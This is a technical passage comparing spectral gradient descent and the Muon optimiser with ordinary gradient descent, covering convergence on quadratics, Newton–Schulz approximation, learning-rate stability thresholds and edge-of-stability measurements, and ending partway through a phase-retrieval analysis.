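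SpecGD reaches the minimum in one step if the singular values of the initial error are equal, however uneven the curvatures are. If EEᵀ = cI, then GGᵀ = HEEᵀH = cH². The polar factor of G is then (GGᵀ)^(−1/2)G = H⁻¹HE/√c = E/√c. H cancels, so the step follows the straight line to the minimum.

### The conditioning of the error

The cancellation is partly present for other errors too. A GD step changes the weights by −γHE. Shulgin and colleagues show that if the error E has full row rank, a SpecGD step changes them by −γAE, where the singular values of A are the reciprocals of those of E, whatever H is. SpecGD in effect preconditions the gradient, meaning that it rescales the gradient by a matrix to compensate for uneven curvature, and the current error determines that matrix.

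The two worst cases are therefore the same formula with different inputs. With line search, each step removes at least the fraction

4k / (1 + k)²

of the loss. For GD, k is the condition number of H. For SpecGD, it is the condition number of the current error. With k = 3 the fraction is 75%, and with k = 100 it is about 4%.

SpecGD rarely comes close to its worst case, which depends on a different condition number. The exact fraction of the loss it removes each step is N²/(2TL), which depends on the spread of all the error's singular values, weighted by curvature, and not just on the largest and smallest. For example, if the error is a large square matrix of random Gaussian numbers, its condition number is very large, but with equal curvatures SpecGD still removes about 72% of the loss on its first step.

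SpecGD can be much faster than GD. On 50 × 50 problems with Gaussian starts, Shulgin and colleagues counted the steps needed to cut the loss by a factor of a million. GD's step count grew roughly in proportion to the condition number of H, while SpecGD's grew only slowly when it used a tuned gradient-scaled step. At a condition number of 10,000, GD needed more than 100 times as many steps as SpecGD. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) reports a similar contrast on matrix factorisation, which is not a quadratic problem. At condition numbers up to 625, Muon stayed fast while GD slowed down.

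The condition number of H does not determine which rule is faster. In *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics*, Gonon, Muşat and Boumal (2026) built seven 100 × 100 problems whose curvatures all ran from 0.001 to 10 but were distributed differently within that range. They ran GD and fixed-size SpecGD for 500 steps from 100 random starts. On each problem, one rule did better from every start, but which rule it was depended on the problem.

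| Distribution of curvatures | GD's best loss divided by SpecGD's |
|---|---|
| One large, 99 small | 949 |
| Geometric decay from the largest | 78 |
| Clustered at both ends | 2.5 |
| Denser towards the small end | 0.02 |
| Uniform | 0.01 |
| Bell-shaped | Near 0 |
| 99 large, one small | Near 0 |

SpecGD lowered the loss by a similar factor on all seven, so most of the variation comes from GD's performance. When one direction has curvature 10 and the other 99 have curvature 0.001, GD with a learning rate of 0.1 removes the error in the sharp direction in one step. It shrinks the error in the other 99 by only 0.01% per step, or about 5% over the whole run. When 99 directions have curvature 10 and one has curvature 0.001, the same learning rate removes the error in 99 directions in one step.

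The test used only three learning rates, each ten times the next, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. SpecGD is also at a disadvantage because its steps have a fixed size, which keeps it from settling at the minimum. *Constant Step Sizes for Muon-Type Spectral Optimizers on Strongly Convex Quadratics* proves that SpecGD fails to settle from almost every starting point at every constant learning rate, whereas the gradient-scaled form converges if the rate is small enough. But Gonon and colleagues also tried decaying learning rates, momentum and Newton–Schulz, and the winners stayed essentially the same. They add that the pattern that suits SpecGD, a few large curvatures and many small ones, resembles what others have found in neural networks. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) reports that in transformers the best step size is more than ten times smaller in the leading directions than in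 the bulk.

### Tiny singular values

SpecGD is slow when most of the error lies in a few directions and a little lies in each of the others. Shulgin and colleagues give an example with equal curvatures and ten singular values, one equal to 1 and nine equal to 0.0001, where GD finishes in one step.

SpecGD subtracts the mean, about 0.1, from every singular value. The large one falls to 0.9, while the nine tiny ones overshoot to about −0.1, which creates error in nine directions that had almost none. The loss falls by a tenth. The next mean is 0.18, which leaves one singular value of 0.72 and nine of size 0.08. From then on, each step removes 36% of the remaining loss. With d singular values, each of these later steps multiplies the loss by (1 − 2/d)², so it removes only 0.4% when d = 1000.

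Uneven curvature can make this worse. Suppose one direction is flat and holds nearly all the error, and the other d − 1 directions are k times as sharp. GD with line search is almost finished after one step, but SpecGD progresses only as fast as GD does in its worst case with a condition number of (d − 1)k.

The problem disappears if the nine tiny singular values are exactly zero, because the gradient then has rank one and the two rules coincide. The exact polar factor changes discontinuously when a singular value reaches zero, so a direction with an error of 0.0001 gets the full step but would get no step if its error were zero.

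### Better steps, worse paths

SpecGD can make the better step from every point it visits and still be slower than GD overall. Gonon and colleagues showed this on a 100 × 100 problem with 99 curvatures of 1 and one of 1,000. At each point they computed the line-search step of both rules and took whichever lowered the loss more. This greedy procedure chose SpecGD every time, but it was far slower than GD with line search.

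A rough calculation explains the result. From a typical random start, SpecGD's first step removes about 97% of the loss and GD's about 91%. But GD's short first step removes nearly all the error in the sharp direction, so its next step can be long and remove most of the rest. GD keeps alternating between short and long steps, each removing about 91% of the remaining loss. SpecGD's curvature still includes the full 1,000 even when hardly any error remains in the sharp direction, so from the second step on, each step removes only about a tenth of the remaining loss. A GD step from those same weights would remove even less, so the greedy procedure stays with SpecGD.

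This result differs from the table above, where SpecGD beat GD by a factor of 949 on a problem with one large curvature, because GD used a constant learning rate there. The sharp direction limited GD at every step, and line search removes that limit.

Even for single steps, the better rule can keep changing. Shulgin and colleagues give a 2 × 2 problem with curvatures 10 and 1 in which the better next step along GD's path alternates forever between SpecGD and GD, starting with SpecGD.

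Line search is also a poor way to choose SpecGD's learning rate. If the gradient-scaled learning rate is α/T, then α = 1 is line search. When line search would remove a fraction p of the loss in one step, any other α removes α(2 − α)p, which is less. Yet on a 100 × 100 problem the best constant α was about 1.7, and it converged much faster than line search.

The slow regime arises because subtracting the mean moves every singular value near the mean close to zero. Under line search, the share of singular values below 1% of the largest grew to about 90%, and p fell to 0.01 within 150 steps. A longer step overshoots and turns small singular values into large ones. With α = 1.7, p stayed near 0.6, and each step removed about 31% of the loss (0.51 × 0.6).

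For GD, line search and the best constant learning rate performed about equally well. The same difference between SpecGD and GD appeared in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 5,000 small images. Line search is a fair way to compare two directions at one point, but it understates what SpecGD can do over a whole run, so tuned learning rates give a better comparison there.

### Rotation and the Zipf experiment

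Sign descent, which steps along the sign of each gradient entry, also works well under some uneven curvatures, so SpecGD could just be doing the same thing with more computation.

Shulgin and colleagues used a simple model of language by Kunstner and Bach, in which a matrix predicts the next token from the current one by linear regression. Each token has its own input coordinate, so H is diagonal and each curvature is the frequency of a token. In natural text, the k-th most common token has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). They used 100 tokens with frequencies proportional to 1/k^a, where a was 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and tuned the learning rate for each rule.

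On the original problem, SpecGD and sign descent were both fast, and sign descent cut the loss by a factor of 10¹⁵ in about 200 steps. The researchers then rotated the coordinates at random, which keeps the curvatures but mixes the tokens. SpecGD needed exactly as many steps as before for every random seed, but sign descent still had between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² of the initial loss left after 1,000 steps.

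The result for SpecGD follows from algebra. Rotating a matrix rotates its singular directions and leaves its singular values unchanged, so the polar factor of a rotated gradient is the rotated polar factor. GD also has this property, as does Muon with momentum and Newton–Schulz. Taking the signs of entries does not, so sign descent depends on having the sharp directions lined up with the coordinates.

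If every token had the same distribution of next tokens, W* would have rank one, and SpecGD starting from zero would reduce to GD. The experiment avoided this by giving each token a slightly different distribution. It shows that SpecGD and sign descent are robust to uneven curvature for different reasons, though a linear model of token pairs is far from explaining Muon's results on language models.

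### Newton–Schulz as a softened polar factor

Muon's approximation of the polar factor is least accurate for tiny singular values. When a singular value s is tiny, the cubic and fifth-power terms of the Newton–Schulz polynomial are negligible, so each round multiplies s by 3.4445, and five rounds multiply it by 3.4445⁵, or about 485.

Newton–Schulz maps a singular value of 0.0001 (measured after dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm) to 0.0485 and one of 0.00001 to 0.00485, so the tenfold difference between them remains, as it would under GD. Singular values above roughly 1/485, or 0.002, are mapped close to 1, as with the exact polar factor. Newton–Schulz therefore behaves like the softened rule s/√(s² + ε), with √ε = 1/485. Each additional round lowers this threshold by a factor of 3.4.

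The Newton–Schulz approximation helps in the slow regime. In the example with nine singular values of 0.0001, it moves those directions much less than the large one, and it recovered quickly where exact SpecGD did not. Three rounds worked better than five. According to a comment in the original Muon code, which the software package NequIP reproduces, the designers chose the coefficients for a different reason: they wanted the steepest possible slope at zero to reduce the number of rounds needed.

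The approximation makes less difference elsewhere. On one of the seven problems of Gonon and colleagues, which has one large curvature and 99 small ones, it gave a loss 33 times lower than the exact polar factor did. It was slightly better on one other problem and 20% to 40% worse on the remaining five.

Muon's whole step also becomes proportional to the gradient, as in GD, once the gradient is much smaller than the 10⁻⁷ that Muon adds to the Frobenius norm. *Constant Step Sizes for Muon-Type Spectral Optimizers on Strongly Convex Quadratics* proves that such a rule, run without momentum, converges to the minimum, eventually at a rate no better than GD's. However, the proof requires a learning rate below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰/P, and the paper's experiments used an offset of 3.08 rather than 10⁻⁷. At ordinary learning rates, the steps are too long for the gradient to become that small.

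The threshold of 1/485 matters more in practice. Shulgin and colleagues trained a 90-million-parameter transformer with Muon on 1.8 billion tokens and examined the momentum matrices that go into Newton–Schulz. About a quarter of the singular values of the attention matrices were below the threshold. The MLP matrices, the embedding table and the output layer had none below it.

The proportion was highest in the first layer, at 89% for the query matrix, and decreased with depth. Newton–Schulz would need 9 to 18 rounds to treat every direction of the attention matrices as the exact polar factor does, compared with 4 or 5 for the MLP matrices. Over all 50 matrices, the exact polar factor would put about 16% of the update's squared Frobenius norm into the directions below the threshold, while five rounds put about 5% there. The figure of a quarter depends on the cutoff, and other reasonable choices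 gave between 5% and 28%. The problem also occurs in other models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026), which tracked momentum spectra in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, also notes that Newton–Schulz fails to equalise directions with small singular values.

These measurements show that Muon and exact SpecGD take noticeably different steps in a real network, but it is less clear whether the difference helps there. On a quadratic loss, tiny singular values in the gradient come from directions in which the weights have almost no error left. In the transformer, the momentum's directions with tiny singular values were no better aligned with the weakest directions of the weight matrices than random directions would be. They might equally be directions in which the gradient is mostly noise, and a smaller step would then help for a different reason.

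## Large learning rates: when each rule becomes unstable

Muon is reputed to tolerate much larger learning rates than GD. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports this claim with a derivation and an experiment. Its theorems concern fixed-size SpecGD, with an exact polar factor and no momentum.

### Two thresholds from one bound

Let λ be the sharpness at the current weights. If the loss is close to quadratic over the length of a step D, then

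L(W + D) ≤ L(W) + ⟨G, D⟩ + ½λ‖D‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The last term treats every direction as if it were the sharpest one.

The GD step is −ηG, so the linear term is −ηF² and the curvature term is ½λη²F². Their sum is negative when

η < 2/λ

The fixed-size spectral step is −ηUVᵀ. Its linear term is −ηN, and with r nonzero singular values its curvature term is ½λη²r. The sum is negative when

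η < (2/λ) × (N/r)

N/r is the mean singular value of the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues call these two limits the maximal stable learning rates, although the bound only guarantees that one step lowers the loss at rates below them. The loss may still fall at higher rates if the step largely avoids the sharpest direction.

Whether the spectral rule tolerates a larger learning rate than GD depends on the size of the gradient. For a gradient with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is 3.25, so the spectral threshold is 6.5/λ, compared with 2/λ for GD. If the gradient shrinks tenfold and λ stays the same, the spectral threshold drops to 0.65/λ while GD's stays at 2/λ.

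| Gradient's singular values | Rule | Threshold for η | Frobenius length of the step at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | GD | 2/λ | 20.3/λ |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | Fixed-size SpecGD | 6.5/λ | 13/λ |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | GD | 2/λ | 2.03/λ |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Fixed-size SpecGD | 0.65/λ | 1.3/λ |

So the spectral rule has the higher threshold exactly when the mean singular value is above 1. This cutoff is arbitrary because the comparison depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies λ and every singular value by 100, which divides GD's threshold by 100 and leaves the spectral threshold unchanged.

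The step lengths are easier to compare. GD's longest guaranteed step has length 2F/λ, and the spectral rule's has length 2N/(λ√r), which is never longer. As with line search on a quadratic, the spectral direction cannot do better than GD's when the comparison uses a single number for curvature.

The comparison changes when curvature differs between directions. Suppose the gradient's strongest direction has curvature λ and the other three have almost none. GD then lowers the loss for learning rates up to η = 2.06/λ, where its step has length 20.9/λ. The spectral step lowers the loss up to η = 26/λ, where it has length 52/λ. The spectral step's advantage here is real, but it comes from how the curvature is distributed, which the two thresholds leave out.

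The ratio N/σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value, shrinks as the gradient's spectrum becomes more concentrated. It is 4 for four equal singular values and 1.3 for singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, and it approaches 1 as one direction takes over. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that this ratio controls the gap between the rules, but they incorrectly state that it grows with concentration.

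The falling threshold matters most late in training, when gradients are small. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) proves, under assumptions about the curvature near the minimum, that Muon can overshoot at this stage even when its learning rate is small, in proportion to the remaining distance from the minimum. Muon and GD with momentum start from the same weights and momentum. Muon's first step lowers the loss, but its second raises it above the starting value, whereas two steps of GD with momentum leave the loss lower. The proof picks the learning rate that produces the overshoot, so the theorem does not show that Muon usually fails in this way.

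### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Nguyen and colleagues trained CifarNet, a small convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 set of labelled colour images. They compared SGD and Muon on the convolutional layers only, and trained all other parameters with a fixed, separately tuned optimiser. They removed batch normalisation, which rescales activations using minibatch statistics, because it can hide instability. They tested learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, each held constant throughout a run.

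SGD and Muon both trained reliably at the lower learning rates. At the higher rates, SGD diverged within the first few iterations, with or without momentum, while Muon's loss kept falling smoothly. Over the first 50 steps at a high rate, SGD's weights and gradients grew rapidly together, whereas Muon's weights grew gradually and its gradients stayed under control.

That result is useful for setting this network's learning rate, since Muon is much the more stable of the two rules between 0.0005 and 0.01. But the same learning rate can give the two rules steps of different sizes, so the sweep doesn't show which rule can take longer steps without becoming unstable. It also doesn't test the two formulas, which would require measuring λ and the mean singular value and comparing the predicted limits with the observed ones. Muon's limit lay outside the range tested.

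SGD's rapid failure also has a simpler explanation. A GD step that overshoots can land where the gradient is larger, which makes the next step longer, and the steps can keep growing. Fixing the step size prevents this. At η = 0.01, an exact polar factor moves a weight matrix by at most 0.01 in spectral norm per step, so by at most 0.5 after 50 steps, however large the gradients become. Dividing the gradient by its Frobenius norm would give GD the same protection without equalising the singular values. The sweep did not include a run with that rule, which would have separated the effect of a fixed step size from the effect of a flat spectrum.

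Muon does fail at high enough learning rates. In a GPT-2-style transformer without the normalisation layers before and after its main stack, trained at a rate of 0.2, Muon's loss fell at first but rose sharply after about 270 steps, while SGD's rose almost from the start. Training remained stable when Nguyen and colleagues added a layer called FrobNorm, which divides its input by the input's Frobenius norm. FrobNorm also helped both rules on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.25. After eight epochs, Muon's validation accuracy was more than 80% with FrobNorm, compared with less than 50% without it. SGD reached nearly 60% with FrobNorm but failed to train without it. These results fit another part of the analysis, in which large layer inputs raise λ and so lower both thresholds.

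### A preconditioner that changes at every step

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a theorem on convergence speed. They write the spectral step as −η(GGᵀ)^(−1/2)G, which is GD preconditioned by (GGᵀ)^(−1/2). If a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, one step with a learning rate of 1/b removes at least a fraction a/b of the remaining loss.

For a single step on a quadratic this is sound. The theorem then repeats it t times and concludes that at most (1 − a/b)ᵗ of the loss remains. That would be right for a fixed preconditioner, but this one depends on the gradient, so a, b and the learning rate 1/b all change at every step. What the argument supports is a product,

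(1 − a₁/b₁)(1 − a₂/b₂) … (1 − aₜ/bₜ)

with a new learning rate each time. To get a steady geometric rate from it, one needs a positive lower bound on all the ratios, and the theorem's assumptions do not provide one.

The conclusion is false at a constant learning rate. On the loss w²/2, b equals 1/|w|, which grows without limit near the minimum. SpecGD with fixed-size updates can then alternate between two points forever.

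Another problem with the claim that Muon's rate is better than GD's is that it relies on a version of K-FAC, which approximates a layer's Hessian using one matrix for its inputs and another for its outputs. Nguyen and colleagues use GGᵀ for the output matrix, and the preconditioner then cancels half of it by construction. In the earlier least-squares problem, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, not on GGᵀ. Putting that Hessian into the same lemma makes a/b worse than GD's ratio by a factor equal to the gradient's condition number. The earlier quadratic experiments found that actual steps on least squares can be much better than this bound, so the lemma seems a poor guide to which rule is faster.

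The paper's measurements do favour Muon. With batch normalisation restored, a decaying schedule and an initial rate of 0.05 for both rules, Muon reached every accuracy milestone from 70% to 91% several epochs before SGD. It also did better at rates of 0.1 for Muon and 0.01 for SGD, which the paper calls the best from the sweep. But the sweep stopped at 0.01 and was run without batch normalisation, so it could not have found the best rate for either rule in this setting.

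### The edge of stability

The thresholds so far assume a fixed λ. In a neural network, λ changes during training, and how far it rises depends on the learning rate.

On a quadratic loss, GD multiplies the error along a direction of curvature c by 1 − ηc at every step. If c is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the error changes sign at each step and grows. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when full-batch GD trains a neural network, the sharpness rises during the first part of training until it reaches about 2/η, and then hovers there. It settles near 200 at η = 0.01 and near 400 at η = 0.005. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up and down from one step to the next but keeps falling over longer periods.

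The quadratic approximation explains why the weights start to oscillate but not why they stay bounded. The usual explanation is that as the oscillation along the sharpest direction grows, the loss's third-order terms push the weights towards regions of lower sharpness. The oscillation then dies down, and the sharpness can rise again.

Measuring 2/λ late in a GD run may therefore reveal little beyond that run's learning rate. Comparing update rules requires knowing which measure of curvature stays near the stability limit under each rule.

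### Curvature along the step

Islamov and colleagues begin with the curvature that a step actually meets. For a step D of any rule, define κ by

κ = 2 × (L(W + D) − L(W) − ⟨G, D⟩) / (size of D)²

Directional smoothness is the part of the loss change that the gradient does not predict, relative to the squared size of the step. It is an average curvature between the old weights and the new ones.

For gradient-scaled SpecGD, the step −ηN·UVᵀ has spectral norm ηN, and ⟨G, D⟩ is −ηN². Putting both into the definition and rearranging gives

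L(W + D) − L(W) = −ηN²(1 − ηκ/2)

The loss falls exactly when κ is below 2/η. The same identity holds for GD if we replace N with F and measure the step in the Frobenius norm. For fixed-size SpecGD, the loss changes by −η(N − ηκ/2), so it falls exactly when κ/N < 2/η.

The identity does not assume a quadratic loss or a small step, but because it is so general, it explains rather little by itself. Whatever the cause, κ must lie below 2/η while the loss falls steadily and move around 2/η once the loss starts to oscillate. The thresholds of Nguyen and colleagues are the worst case of the same condition, where κ takes its largest possible value on a quadratic, which is rλ for a spectral step.

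### Generalised sharpness

κ depends on the direction of one particular step. Islamov and colleagues therefore also define a generalised sharpness S, the largest curvature over all directions of size 1 in the rule's own norm:

S = max ⟨D, H[D]⟩ over all D of size 1

Here H[D] is the Hessian applied to D. With the Frobenius norm, S is the ordinary sharpness λ. With the spectral norm, D can have many singular values equal to 1, so S adds up curvature from many directions. In a least-squares layer with at least as many outputs as inputs, this S is the total curvature T from the rank criterion, and λ is the peak curvature P. For a whole network, the size of D is the largest spectral norm among its layers.

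S is never smaller than λ, because a matrix with Frobenius norm 1 has a spectral norm of at most 1. The learning-rate limit for gradient-scaled SpecGD, 2/S, is therefore at or below GD's limit of 2/λ at the same weights. By this measure, the result is the reverse of Muon's reputation for tolerating larger learning rates than GD, although each unit of SpecGD's learning rate produces a longer step.

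Computing S exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Islamov and colleagues estimate it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. They start from a random D, compute H[D], and replace D with a weighted average of itself and the polar factor of H[D]. After 50 rounds they rescale D to size 1 and record its curvature. They do this from five random starts and keep the largest value. The search can stop at a local maximum, so the estimate may be too low. For SpecGD, at least, using one, five or ten starts made little difference.

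They ran gradient-scaled SpecGD with full-batch gradients on fully connected and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and on a small transformer for a Shakespeare text. In each case κ and S rose to about 2/η, with S often settling slightly above it. On two larger image networks, ResNet20 and VGG11, κ and S again stayed close to 2/η, but the ordinary sharpness λ remained far below it throughout training. Judged by λ alone, SpecGD would have seemed far from its limit. For fixed-size SpecGD on CIFAR-10, κ/N and S/N stayed around 2/η.

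SpecGD was paused at several points and continued on a frozen quadratic approximation of the loss, to check whether S marks a real change in behaviour. Before S reached 2/η, the loss on the approximation stayed close to the true loss. Afterwards it quickly diverged, while training on the true loss carried on. So SpecGD, like GD, seems to depend on changes in the curvature to avoid diverging.

Under GD, κ stays near zero until the sharpness crosses 2/η, whereas under SpecGD it starts to climb earlier, when the weights oscillate on the frozen quadratic but do not yet diverge. Islamov and colleagues leave the cause of this intermediate regime open.

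### Muon above the preconditioned threshold

Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, trained a network with five hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. They trained for 1,000 steps with full-batch gradients, squared error and no weight decay, and ran Muon with μ = 0.9 at two learning rates.

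Čović and colleagues measured the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian multiplied by the matrix that turns Muon's momentum into its update. For GD with momentum μ, the stability limit on a quadratic rises from 2/η to (2 + 2μ)/η, which is 3.8/η here because μ = 0.9. Earlier work had found that the preconditioned sharpness of Adam and RMSprop (roughly, Adam without momentum) hovers near the corresponding limits, and they reproduced this. Adam's sharpness oscillated around its limit, and RMSprop's stayed slightly above its own. Muon's rose clearly above 3.8/η, but its loss did not diverge.

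This seems to contradict Islamov and colleagues, who find spectral rules close to the threshold. But the two groups measured different things. For exact SpecGD without momentum on a local quadratic, the measures always come in the same order:

κ/N ≤ S/N ≤ preconditioned sharpness

κ, S and the preconditioned sharpness are each the curvature along a direction D divided by a measure of D's size. For κ, D is the step itself, and for S it is the direction that makes the ratio largest, so κ cannot exceed S. For the preconditioned sharpness, the divisor is a weighted sum of the squared lengths of D along the gradient's output directions, with the gradient's singular values as weights. None of those lengths exceeds the spectral norm of D, and the weights add up to N, so this divisor is at most the one in S/N, which is N times the squared spectral norm.

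The gap can be very large. Suppose the curvature is 1 in every direction.

| Gradient's singular values | κ/N | S/N | Preconditioned sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 10, 1, 1, 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 100 |

One weak direction in the gradient raises the preconditioned sharpness a hundredfold but barely changes the other two measures. Newton–Schulz, which does not fully equalise very weak directions, would reduce the 100 to about 47. At a learning rate of η = 1, the threshold 2/η is 2. κ/N and S/N are well below it in both rows, but the preconditioned sharpness in the second row is far above it.

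A preconditioned sharpness above 2/η would lead to divergence if the preconditioner stayed fixed, but in fixed-size SpecGD the preconditioner changes with the gradient. For the loss w²/2, starting at w = 0.001 with η = 0.1 gives a threshold of 20 and a preconditioned sharpness of 1/|w| = 1,000. The first step takes w to −0.099. With the same preconditioner, the next step would take it to about 9.8, and the error would keep growing 99-fold per step. But the gradient at −0.099 is 99 times larger than before, so the preconditioned sharpness is now only about 10, and the next step brings w back to 0.001. The weight keeps alternating between these two values, although the preconditioned sharpness is 50 times the threshold on every other step.

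On any quadratic with a minimum, fixed-size SpecGD stays bounded in this way at any learning rate. Its loss falls whenever N is larger than ηS/2, so if the weights move far from the minimum, the gradient grows and the next steps reduce the loss. If the learning rate is too large, SpecGD keeps circling at a higher loss, whereas GD with a learning rate above 2/λ diverges from almost every starting point.

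Čović and colleagues suggest another reason, that Muon's updates line up poorly with the sharpest directions of the preconditioned Hessian. They attribute this to Muon's preconditioner mixing weights, while Adam's and RMSprop's scale each weight separately, but they did not measure the alignment. An experiment by Islamov and colleagues counts against mixing as the main cause. They shortened the memory of RMSprop's running average, so that its preconditioner changed quickly while still scaling each weight separately. RMSprop's preconditioned sharpness then also rose well above 2/η. A quickly changing preconditioner is evidently enough to push sharpness past the threshold, although poor alignment might contribute in Muon's case. Measuring S/N in the runs of Čović and colleagues would help determine whether it does.

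Under Muon, ordinary sharpness rose as the loss fell, much as it did under Adam and RMSprop. Once training had converged, it dropped rapidly under Muon but levelled off under the other two. Neither explanation obviously accounts for this behaviour.

### More than one edge

A learning rate η above 2/S might not lead to divergence, even on a fixed quadratic. Islamov and colleagues proved that, below 2/S, gradient-scaled rules converge from every starting point on a quadratic with positive curvature. Above 2/S, they proved only that the rules diverge from some starting point. If D is the direction that attains the maximum S, an error along D stays along D, and each step multiplies it by 1 − ηS, so it grows when η > 2/S. The rules might behave differently from a starting point off this line.

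On a quadratic, GD diverges from almost every starting point when the learning rate is above its limit, because the Frobenius norm comes from a sum of squares. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) prove that, among smooth norms, only those that come from a sum of squares, possibly weighted, guarantee this divergence on every quadratic. For any other smooth norm, there is a quadratic and a learning rate above 2/S for which the method still converges from a region of starting points.

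The simplest example has two weights and a norm that combines ordinary length with a norm based on fourth powers. Each step multiplies an error along (1, −1) by 1 − 1.5η and an error along (1, 1) by 1 − η, so the first direction becomes unstable at η = 4/3 and the second at η = 2. At η = 1.6 the factors are −1.4 and −0.6. Each direction also attracts nearby errors, so runs that start close to (1, −1) diverge and runs that start close to (1, 1) converge. In simulations, about a third of the starting directions converged for learning rates between 4/3 and 2. Other examples have any number of these stability thresholds, and the later ones can be arbitrarily far above 2/S.

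This explanation does not extend to Muon, because Zaika and Shumaylov find that the mechanism fails for the spectral norm, which is not smooth. A convergent region like the one around (1, 1) requires a direction that attracts its neighbours while errors along it are still shrinking. Under gradient-scaled SpecGD with a full-rank gradient, a direction starts to attract its neighbours only at the learning rate where errors along it start to grow. This doesn't rule out other kinds of convergent region, but the frozen-quadratic runs of Islamov and colleagues diverged soon after S reached 2/η, which suggests that training does not usually end up in such regions.

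### Minibatches and language models

In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked several of these measures in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of their runs used Muon without momentum.

The polar factor of a noisy minibatch gradient points partly in the wrong direction, so it achieves only a fraction ρ of the decrease that the full gradient would allow. The loss therefore falls, on average over minibatches, when κ/N is below 2ρ/η. Chen and colleagues prove that, unless the gradients shrink quickly enough, κ/N cannot stay below this limit by a fixed margin forever. If it did, every step would lower the loss by an amount proportional to N, and the loss would eventually go below its minimum.

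In a model with 130 million parameters, κ/N approached 2ρ/η and stayed near it at all four learning rates tested, from 0.02 to 0.12. S/N was much larger and approached 2/η after κ/N had reached its limit. So both kinds of threshold appear in the same run, at different levels of curvature.

The average one-step change in the loss can be close to zero without the weights bouncing back and forth, although they do bounce when GD runs at its limit on a quadratic in one variable. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine between consecutive updates, which is −1 for a complete reversal and 0 for perpendicular steps. Its median over each run was between −0.048 and −0.032, although larger batches brought it closer to −1 in their other experiments. With momentum of 0.95, the median was 0.712, so consecutive updates mostly pointed in similar directions, yet κ/N still hovered around its limit.

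Two gradients can have the same κ/N but different cosines between successive updates. Suppose the curvature is 1 in three directions. If the gradient's singular values are all 0.8η, a step of η overshoots in all three directions and the next update reverses completely, so the cosine is −1. If the singular values are 0.1η, 1.1η and 1.2η, the step overshoots only in the direction with the smallest singular value, and the cosine is 1/3. The singular values have the same sum in both cases, so κ/N is 1.25/η for both gradients.

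Chen and colleagues also took the weights from step 7,000 of the 130-million-parameter run and continued training with the learning rate halved, unchanged or doubled. Doubling it pushed κ/N to 88% above its limit, and the next steps raised the loss on average. After 1,000 more steps, κ/N was back within 1% of the limit. At the end of training, after the usual learning-rate decay, the run with the doubled rate had the lower validation loss. The 22-million-parameter model gave the same result. A learning rate that raises the loss at first is therefore not necessarily too large, which is another reason not to treat a one-step threshold as the maximum useful rate.

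A rule with a high stability limit can still be sensitive to the exact learning rate. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports on transformers that send each token through only some of their subnetworks. At one to eight times the tuned learning rate, the final loss was on average 0.24 above its lowest value with Muon and 0.18 above it with AdamW. Muon was therefore more sensitive than AdamW to excessive learning rates in these models, though the comparison does not include GD.

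## Learning a signal when the inputs vary most in an irrelevant direction

An update rule that is stable and lowers the loss quickly may still be slow to find the part of the input that matters. This can happen when the inputs vary most along a direction irrelevant to the task, much like the large offset in ReLU activations. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in a network simple enough to follow from its starting weights to the solution.

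### Phase retrieval as a two-layer network

The task is phase retrieval, which takes its name from an imaging problem where a detector records the intensity of a wave but not its phase. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the target is

y = (w·x)² + noise

The unit vector w is the hidden signal the network has to learn. Squaring removes the sign of w·x, so w and −w fit the data equally well.

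The inputs x are Gaussian, with variance 1 + s along one direction, v, and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to v. The number s is the spike strength. With s = 99, for example, the inputs spread ten times as far along v as along any direction perpendicular to it. Since v is perpendicular to w, the part of x along v carries no information about y.

Each neuron squares the dot product of its weights and the input, and the network outputs the sum of these squares. If the neurons' weights are the columns of W, the output is xᵀMx, where M = WWᵀ. The network has no error when M = wwᵀ, for instance when one neuron has weights w and the others' weights are all zero.

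Alignment with the signal is the cosine of the angle between M and wwᵀ, treating both matrices as long lists of numbers:

alignment = wᵀMw / ‖M‖

Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm. Alignment is 1 when M is a positive multiple of wwᵀ and 0 when M has no component along wwᵀ. Alignment measures only direction, so a perfectly aligned network can still have outputs that are far too small.

### Three numbers

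The analysis starts from d neurons whose weights are perpendicular and equally short, so M is a small multiple of the identity matrix and no direction has a head start. It also uses the population loss, the average over all possible inputs, which removes minibatch noise from the gradient. All directions other than w and v then play the same role, and they go on doing so throughout training. Under both rules, M therefore keeps the form

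M = a·wwᵀ + b·vvᵀ + c·P

where P projects onto the other d − 2 directions. The whole state of training comes down to a for the signal, b for the irrelevant direction and c for everything else. The alignment is a/√(a² + b² + (d − 2)c²). At the start a = b = c, so it equals 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000.

Let m be the network's average output, which is a + (1 + s)b + (d − 2)c. The average target is 1. The gradient is W with its part along each direction multiplied by a number g:

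| Direction | g |
|---|---|
| Signal (a) | 4(m + 2a − 3) |
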